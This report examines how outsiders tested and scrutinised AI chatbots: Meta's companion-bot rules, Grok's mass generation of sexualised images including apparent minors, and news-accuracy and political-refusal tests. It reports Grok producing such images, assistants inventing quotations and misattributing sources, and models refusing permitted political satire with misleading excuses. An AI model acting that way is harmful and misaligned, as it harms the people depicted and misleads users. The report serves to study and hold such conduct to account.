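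The FTC followed on 11 September with orders to seven companies: Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. According to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*, the agency wanted to know how old the users of companion chatbots were, how long they spent on them and how the companies tested for harm. It also asked the companies, which held the records, how common sexual exchanges with minors were, a figure the Journal couldn't get from its tests.

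Officials had other concerns besides the leaked document, so the contrast between April and August supports but does not prove the idea that a leak moves them more than a test does. On the same day as its story about the rules, Reuters published one about a retiree who died after a flirtatious Meta chatbot had invited him to meet. When Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September, three parents testified about harm their children had suffered while using chatbots. Zuckerberg declined to testify. Two days later, Hawley widened the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and gave them and Meta until 17 October to hand over documents, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

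### What had come of it by late 2026

Hawley's subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings, and it isn't publicly known whether Meta supplied the drafts. A senator's letter does not by itself oblige a company to answer. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that Meta had still not fully answered five letters from 2025. Those letters concerned other matters, such as advertising aimed at teenagers and child safety in virtual reality, but they show that a company can go months without fully answering senators.

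The investigation led towards legislation. In October 2025, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). *GUARD Act* (2025), a page on the bill tracker Congress Docket, lists 11 May as the date the bill joined the queue for a Senate vote, its last recorded step. A separate set of children's safety bills, some of them on chatbots, has also cleared a Senate committee, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicts a clash with a package the House has already passed.

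States have got further, and *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists laws on companion chatbots in California, New York and Connecticut. California's law lets people sue a company directly instead of waiting for a regulator. The Meta stories can't be the only cause of these laws, since New York passed its law in May 2025 and California's bill was already before the legislature when Reuters published. *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes the states' activity partly to inaction in Congress.

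Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that lawmakers are overreacting. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that would burden companies without protecting children much. Ambrose favours parental controls and narrow safeguards over age checks and outright bans, which could cut children off from useful tools. Better data on how often chatbots harm children would help settle the dispute, but neither the tests nor the leaked rules provided any.

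The FTC's orders could provide it because, unlike the senators' letters, they are legally binding. But the agency does not appear to have published any results from them, and such studies can be slow. It sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In September 2026 it opened a broader investigation into the safety of AI systems, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

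The fullest new evidence about Meta's chatbots came from a lawsuit that had started before either story. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the dangers of Facebook and Instagram to children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that state investigators had used accounts posing as children to document sexual solicitation and see how Meta responded. The state then used discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, to obtain internal emails and messages about the chatbots that reporters could not have compelled Meta to release.

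The court filing became public on 26 January 2026. It alleged that Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). However, Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* notes that the messages in the filing show he opposed explicit conversations with minors, though he also rejected parental controls on the feature. Meta's spokesman called the state's account inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The filing still supports what the Journal's unnamed sources had said a year earlier about disagreements between Zuckerberg and safety staff.

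On 24 March 2026 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had knowingly broken the state's consumer-protection law (Washington Examiner, *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*, 2026). The verdict was about social media, not chatbots, so it can't count as a result of the chatbot reporting. Neither can the case that four states were due to take to trial on 18 August 2026, which *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as a dispute over addictive features and the collection of children's data.

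In October 2025, Meta announced further changes. It said that teen accounts on Instagram would by default show only content that might appear in a PG-13 film, and that the same limits would apply to AI chats. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocacy groups were sceptical.

### The source's legal position

Reuters did not say how it got the standards, but it could not have written its story without a copy. Getting one takes an insider willing to run a risk, and often a reporter whom that insider already trusts. Only a newsroom with money can keep a reporter on one company for months, as the Journal did. If a single reporter wrote both of the stories that set off the inquiries, this kind of scrutiny relies on very few people. After the stories ran, the outcome depended on officials deciding to pursue the matter and staying interested.

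American law protects news organizations better than their sources. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the press may publish truthful material on a matter of public concern even if someone else obtained it illegally, provided the publisher took no part in the illegal act. California, where Meta is based, also shields reporters from contempt of court for refusing to name a source.

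No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, so their protection depends on what they disclose and to whom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the act doesn't cover employees who go to the press. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no provision for disclosures to reporters. California's labour code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a manager, and the state's newer law on frontier AI developers protects some who report catastrophic risks.

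None of these fits the Meta document well. A rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child is alarming, but an employee might struggle to name a law it broke. If the source was an employee, Meta could probably have fired them and sued them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows how burdensome such a contract can be. She is a former Meta policy executive who publicly accused the company of working with the Chinese government on censorship. In March 2025 Meta obtained an order from a private arbitrator that restricts her from criticising it. According to *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), published by Hawley's office, the order applies even to true statements and carries severe financial penalties. Hawley is a fierce critic of Meta, which has dismissed the accusations as "old news". But the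 order rests on a contract, not on a finding that she said anything false, and other employees who signed similar terms would face the same risk.

A source who goes to Congress has stronger legal protection. When Grassley and the other senators complained about their unanswered letters, they attached a list of Meta document titles they had received through what they called legally protected disclosures, and asked for those documents. But the public sees only what the senators choose to release. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (September 2025), written by three former federal officials, lists two measures lawmakers might consider that could partly address this: protection for employees and contractors who raise concerns about child safety in AI, and controlled access for researchers to test the chatbots themselves.

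## Sexualised images made by Grok

Outsiders could observe Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, more easily than Meta's chatbots, whose conversations were private. Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned in late 2025. At that time, anyone on X could mention @Grok under a photograph and ask for changes, and the account would post the altered picture as a public reply.

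Researchers could collect these replies and count the sexualised images Grok had made for real users. They didn't have to pose as anyone or invent requests, so xAI could hardly object, as Meta had, that testers had manufactured the problem. But a count of public images misses any that X deleted before researchers collected them, and an image alone doesn't show whether the person in it had consented.

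### The AI Forensics study

The first large count came from AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit funded by grants from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) made two collections covering 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and filtered neither by subject.

One AI Forensics collection held 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. A language model from the French company Mistral classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for an image. The organisation's later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which could overstate the number by as much as fourfold.

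The other collection contained 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that can process images, classified each one by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. It also checked for public figures.

It estimated that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions, though a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The collection also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

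Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. AI Forensics later described this group as "under 18", which leaves out 18-year-olds, but added that the people shown were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in Grok's images looked younger than five. In most of the other examples, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok for something sexual or degrading.

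### How much the 2% can tell us

Two per cent of 20,000 images is 400. If the 20,000 had been a random sample of everything Grok posted, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 1.8% and 2.2%.

The real margin of error is somewhat wider, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Counting each of the 8,500 users as a single observation gives a range of 1.7% to 2.3%. Rounding adds more uncertainty than that, since a published figure of 2% could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%.

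Mistakes about age could be far larger. The median woman in the images looked 22.5, so many were close to the dividing line. If only 200 of the 20,000 images really showed someone aged 18 or younger, and Gemini spotted all 200 but also put 1% of the other 19,800 in that group, it would report 398 images, or about 2%. If Gemini instead never put anyone older in that group but missed half the real cases, the same 2% would mean about 800 real cases. Collecting more images would shrink the sampling error but would not correct either mistake.

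Checking the 400 by hand removes some false alarms, so the figure of 30 is more trustworthy than the 2%. But a human can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old either, and the check could not find any teenagers whom Gemini had classed as adults.

### The larger estimates

On 22 January two organisations published estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok posted about 4.6 million images. The centre, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 of these images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, and from this the centre estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images.

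The centre defined sexualised images broadly, counting any photorealistic image that showed a person in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It did not collect the original photographs or the users' requests, and says it therefore cannot tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) did a separate count for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and described this figure as conservative.

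| Who counted | Dates of the images examined | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised, photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

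The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed everything the Grok account posted in 24 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

The shares differ because the counts cover different dates and use different definitions, so they should not be averaged. In all four counts, sexualised images made up a large part of what Grok was posting. The total number of images is more certain than the shares, because counting them requires no judgement about what a picture shows. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after that.

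### What the figure of 23,000 counts

The centre's most repeated number, an estimated 23,338 sexualised images of children, is based on 101 images in the sample. An AI-assisted search picked out candidates, and staff checked each one to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. Each of the 101 represents about 231 images on X. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The true number could be higher if the search missed some children, or if staff excluded teenagers who could have passed for adults.

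The 101 images are 0.5% of the centre's sample, while Bouchaud's 30 are 0.15% of a sample of the same size. The centre covered a later period and counted sexual poses as well as clothing. Either difference could explain the gap.

The centre's definition of "sexualised" differs from the legal category of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A picture of a child in a swimsuit fits the centre's definition, but whether it is illegal depends on the country and on what else the picture shows. The centre says its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, so the 23,000 figure cannot be a count of it.

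Some later accounts kept this distinction. SpaceDaily carried an AFP story quoting the centre's own wording, that the images "appear to depict children". Others lost it:

- The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* turned the estimate into child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds. The arithmetic is right, but the category is wrong.
- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which also treats the middle of a range as its lower limit.
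- OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international incident monitor, called all three million images non-consensual.

Bouchaud's earlier study was also misreported. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) stated that more than half of the AI-generated images on X showed people with their clothes digitally removed. Bouchaud had counted people in minimal attire in Grok's images only, and had not established what they wore in the originals.

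### From the first reports to X's restrictions

xAI had added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X grew through December. Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | Grok's account posts an apology for a sexualised image of two girls aged about 12 to 16 |
| 29 December | Requests surge shortly after Musk announces one-click editing of images on X |
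| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation, after two members of parliament raise the matter |
| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its study; Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
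| 7 January | Bloomberg publishes Oh's count; Wired and AI Forensics report more explicit material on Grok's own website |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image-making on X to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok by this date |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
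| 14–15 January | X says it will no longer let people use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothes |
| 22 January | The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the New York Times publish their estimates |

The French investigation opened three days before AI Forensics published its study, so the study did not start the official response. Ofcom contacted X the day the study appeared, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, and later attributed its investigation to "widespread reports" about Grok. By then women were replying to the posts to demand that X take down altered pictures of them.

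The study may have added to the pressure for X's first restriction, which came four days later. But that restriction also coincided with Ofcom's deadline and came two days after Bloomberg's report, so the causes can't be separated. The two estimates of 22 January can't have prompted either restriction, because X had already announced both.

AI Forensics measured the scale of the problem when most of the evidence was individual examples, which a company can call isolated. It then repeated the measurement, as the researchers who tested face-analysis software had done. By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%.

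AI Forensics took the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards. If so, X had at least begun to tighten them before it announced the change. A change in who was requesting images could also explain part of the drop, since verified users made 22% of the images before the payment rule and nearly all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objected that X had started charging for the feature instead of removing it.

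The ban on revealing clothes had gaps as well. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Some older pictures also remained online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the centre's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the picture at its direct web address.

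### What stayed out of sight

People can also use Grok through its own website and app, where images are visible only to the person who requested them unless that person shares them. X's January restrictions did not apply there. A researcher watching @Grok on 14 January would have seen a sharp improvement while users of the app could still make sexual images in private.

Outsiders did see some of that material. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some included deepfakes of politicians and images of people who might have been minors. The conversations probably came from Grok's share feature. AI Forensics notes that sharing a chatbot conversation can leave it indexed and open to anyone, even if the user never posts it on a social network.

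People choose which conversations to share, however, so shared ones may be much more sexual than ordinary ones. The 2,000 conversations show that Grok's own tool could produce such material, but not how often it did.

Testers can also open their own accounts. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account while posing as users aged 13 to 17. It found that the website did not check ages and that the app relied on the age users gave. The testers chose the requests themselves, a problem that studying public images had avoided.

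Reports since then disagree about whether the fault persists. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the New York Times examined abuse material on X. In *X continues to host CSAM content*, Hutchinson (2026) took the Canadian findings to mean that Grok was still generating banned images. The Hungarian site PCWPlus wrote in *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* that X had reined Grok in and that the remaining problem was what users posted.

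### The legal risk of looking

Someone who collects thousands of unfiltered images from Grok may end up with illegal ones. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, with no general exemption for journalists or researchers. A person who had fewer than three images can raise a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. English courts have treated knowingly downloading such an image as making one, which is a separate offence. Both countries' laws can also cover realistic computer-generated images.

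A researcher often can't tell whether a picture is illegal without opening it. Automated sorting reduces how many images a person has to see, but someone still has to download them and may have to send them to another company's model. Manually checking the images most likely to show children did the most to make both counts more reliable, but it is also the riskiest step.

AI Forensics recorded the worst outputs without publishing them. It reported suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation with official status in France for reporting such material. People who find these images are legally expected to report them, but doing so doesn't guarantee immunity. The researchers also had to contend with X, which had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier collection of posts. According to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*, the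 company also blocked research by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images.

### The official cases in late 2026

Ofcom can see more than the researchers could because it can demand documents from X. It has also run its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes an audit planned for February and March, in which Ofcom staff would use accounts and devices it controlled.

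On 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the rest and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

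The European Commission opened its investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle argued that X's yearly risk assessments should cover Grok. None of the three assessments X had published did so, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

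Both regulators have less power over Grok's website and apps, where outsiders can see least. AI Forensics wrote in January that the European act did not cover them. Ofcom has warned that British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The French investigation has widened beyond the images. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report from March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. In the United States, where California had already taken action, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer-protection law on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was lagging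 behind its rivals.

Grok's maker, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports such users to the police. This account is hard to reconcile with the public requests. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts worked and that users did not have to get round any safeguard.

Individuals have also gone to court. In July, Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" made by Grok (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). The counts from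 X do not directly contradict his denial, because they could include pictures without nudity.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to general tools as well as dedicated "nudification" apps, because it also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images.

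Under this wording, many of the images that outsiders counted in January seem to fall outside the ban, because a picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini shows neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. AI Forensics had argued that the law should cover more than sexually explicit pictures, since a bikini image made without consent can also humiliate the person in it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

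## Tests by organisations with a stake in the result

News publishers have a commercial stake in their tests of chatbots, unlike AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which don't sell anything that competes with Grok. Publishers lose readers who get their news from chatbots instead, and several are suing AI companies over copyright. They have also run some of the most widely quoted tests of AI products. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds, has tested models made by Meta's competitors. Such testers can be right, but they choose the questions and decide what counts as an error, and either choice can bias a result even if no one falsifies an answer.

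### The broadcasters' test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the largest of these tests, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Staff used the free versions with default settings between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from reading their articles but lifted the blocks for the test.

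A total of 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters graded 2,709 answers. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which meant adding a judgement that the cited article did not contain. For each criterion they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

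The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. In late May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told a broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers, Perplexity attributed apparently invented quotations to the union and the city council.

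The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have come out by late 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the 45% figure was still in use in July, when the EBU called for enforceable rules at an event alongside a United Nations meeting. The answers behind the figure were more than a year old by then.

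The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, which had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of some of the products.

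### How the definition changes the figure

The same 2,709 answers can support very different headlines.

| What counts as a failure | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any issue, however minor | about 2,190 | 81% |
| A significant issue of any kind | about 1,220 | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 848 | 31% |
| A significant inaccuracy in the facts or in a quotation | about 540 | 20% |
| A significant inaccuracy in the facts alone | 464 | 17% |

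Suppose an assistant correctly says that Türkiye is not in the European Union but gives no link. The broadcasters counted the lack of any direct link as a significant sourcing issue, so this answer would fail in the first three rows and pass in the last two.

The definition also changes which product looks worst. Gemini did best on factual accuracy alone, with significant errors in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Counting misquotations as well removes its lead, and counting sourcing errors too puts it far behind the others.

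All five figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 45% is how often a journalist would find something seriously wrong with an answer, including its links. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* used it for a stronger claim, since a correct answer without a link doesn't distort the news.

The wording of the test may also have contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. To see how the assistants treated the broadcasters' articles, the broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini claimed to use a source without linking to it properly, and that source was often the broadcaster named in the instruction. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The BBC/EBU report acknowledges that Gemini may have only claimed to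 follow the instruction.

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%. Most people don't begin a question with the instruction used in the test, so the publishers' interest affected the result through the test's design rather than unfair grading. Asking the same questions with and without the instruction would have shown how large the effect was.

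### Whether the journalists graded fairly

The organisers removed the assistants' names from the answers. If the graders had known which company's product they were marking, that would be a serious objection to the results. Removing the names probably did not disguise the products completely, since several broadcasters remarked on how short Copilot's answers were, and a journalist who had read dozens of answers might have recognised the style.

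The results don't look like retaliation for legal disputes. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025. But Perplexity had the lowest rate of significant issues in the whole study, and in the BBC's own results it did about as well as ChatGPT and Copilot.

Even with the names removed, the journalists knew that every answer came from an AI product that competes with their employers. The organisers did not mix in any answers written by people, so the study can't show how often the same journalists would have found a significant issue in a colleague's summary. The broadcasters acknowledge that all news organisations make errors of this kind, but argue that newsrooms have ways to correct them.

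The journalists also seem to have varied in how strictly they graded. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, though all asked the same core questions. The BBC/EBU report lists differences in how the journalists applied the scale as a likely cause, though the assistants may also work less well in some languages. Staff at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue for evidence. This mostly favoured the AI companies, because it could remove an unfair criticism but would rarely find an error that the first journalist had missed.

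The broadcasters' recommendations deserve more scepticism than their measurements. They want publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their articles, and they want regulators to consider how prominently assistants display public broadcasters' work. Both changes would benefit the broadcasters. An assistant that names the wrong pope needs better information, but that doesn't mean a public broadcaster should supply it.

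Reuters asked the AI companies to comment on the findings. DW, a German broadcaster that also took part in the study, reported that OpenAI had responded to the BBC's earlier test by saying it helped ChatGPT's users find good journalism through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". In that reply, OpenAI described what the product is meant to do and didn't dispute any particular error.

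OpenAI could fairly have said that its product had changed, because the free version of ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5 between the test and publication. Google had less basis for saying this, because Gemini's default model was still 2.5 Flash when the results came out.

Publishers sometimes report favourable results about AI. NPR, an American public broadcaster that had taken part in the EBU study, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to test how chatbots handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

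### The Tow Center's test of AI search

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University studies and serves a profession that AI search tools threaten, although it is not a commercial publisher. In March 2025 it published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight of these tools, in Columbia Journalism Review. The test covered early versions, such as Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3, which their makers have since replaced.

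The researchers randomly picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article. They gave every passage to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They checked by hand whether the tool had identified the right article, publisher and address. They graded an answer as fully correct only if all three were right, and used lower grades to separate incomplete answers from partly or completely wrong ones.

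The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 94%. The tools seldom replied that they couldn't answer, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some links in the responses led to pages that had never existed.

The researchers used only passages whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. This made the task fair, because every article could be found. But it also excluded every passage on which Google failed, so the test can't show that AI search is worse than Google in general. And few people use a chatbot to find the source of a paragraph they already have, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often these tools gave wrong answers to ordinary questions about the news.

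Some publishers in the sample were suing AI companies, while others had sold them licences to use their articles. A licence did not guarantee accurate citation, which complicates the argument of publishers who present licensing as the remedy. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the researchers, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI's statement was nearly identical to the one it had given the BBC a month earlier.

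### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The Oversight Board is a group of 20 experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board's first test of language models, examined whether the models are less likely to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 the Board tested two models each from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and one each from xAI and Meta.

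The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it named four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole. It then asked every model for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two pieces of writing about violence against the target. It made each request five times, for a total of 14,000, and received 13,524 answers.

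Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. To check the software, pairs of reviewers graded 390 answers without seeing its results or each other's grades. The software matched their agreed verdict 97% of the time.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive places. The Board gives separate figures for eight of the ten models.

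| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap appeared in only some kinds of request. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all the requests about violence. Some also gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer criticising Xi Jinping on the ground that it didn't make such flyers about any political leader, but it made one criticising Donald Trump all five times.

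The Oversight Board concludes that the models may be spreading censorship to free countries, and gives the example of protesters in Brisbane who want a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia. But it did not test that situation. Its request began "There is a protest in" and then named the restrictive country, without saying where the user was. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address, but the wording could reasonably mean that the user was going to a protest in Bangkok, where a flyer against the king could lead to prison. Many of the refusals mentioned danger to people. The limerick requests give better evidence of censorship because they don't imply that the user is at a protest. The models refused these less often than the flyer requests.

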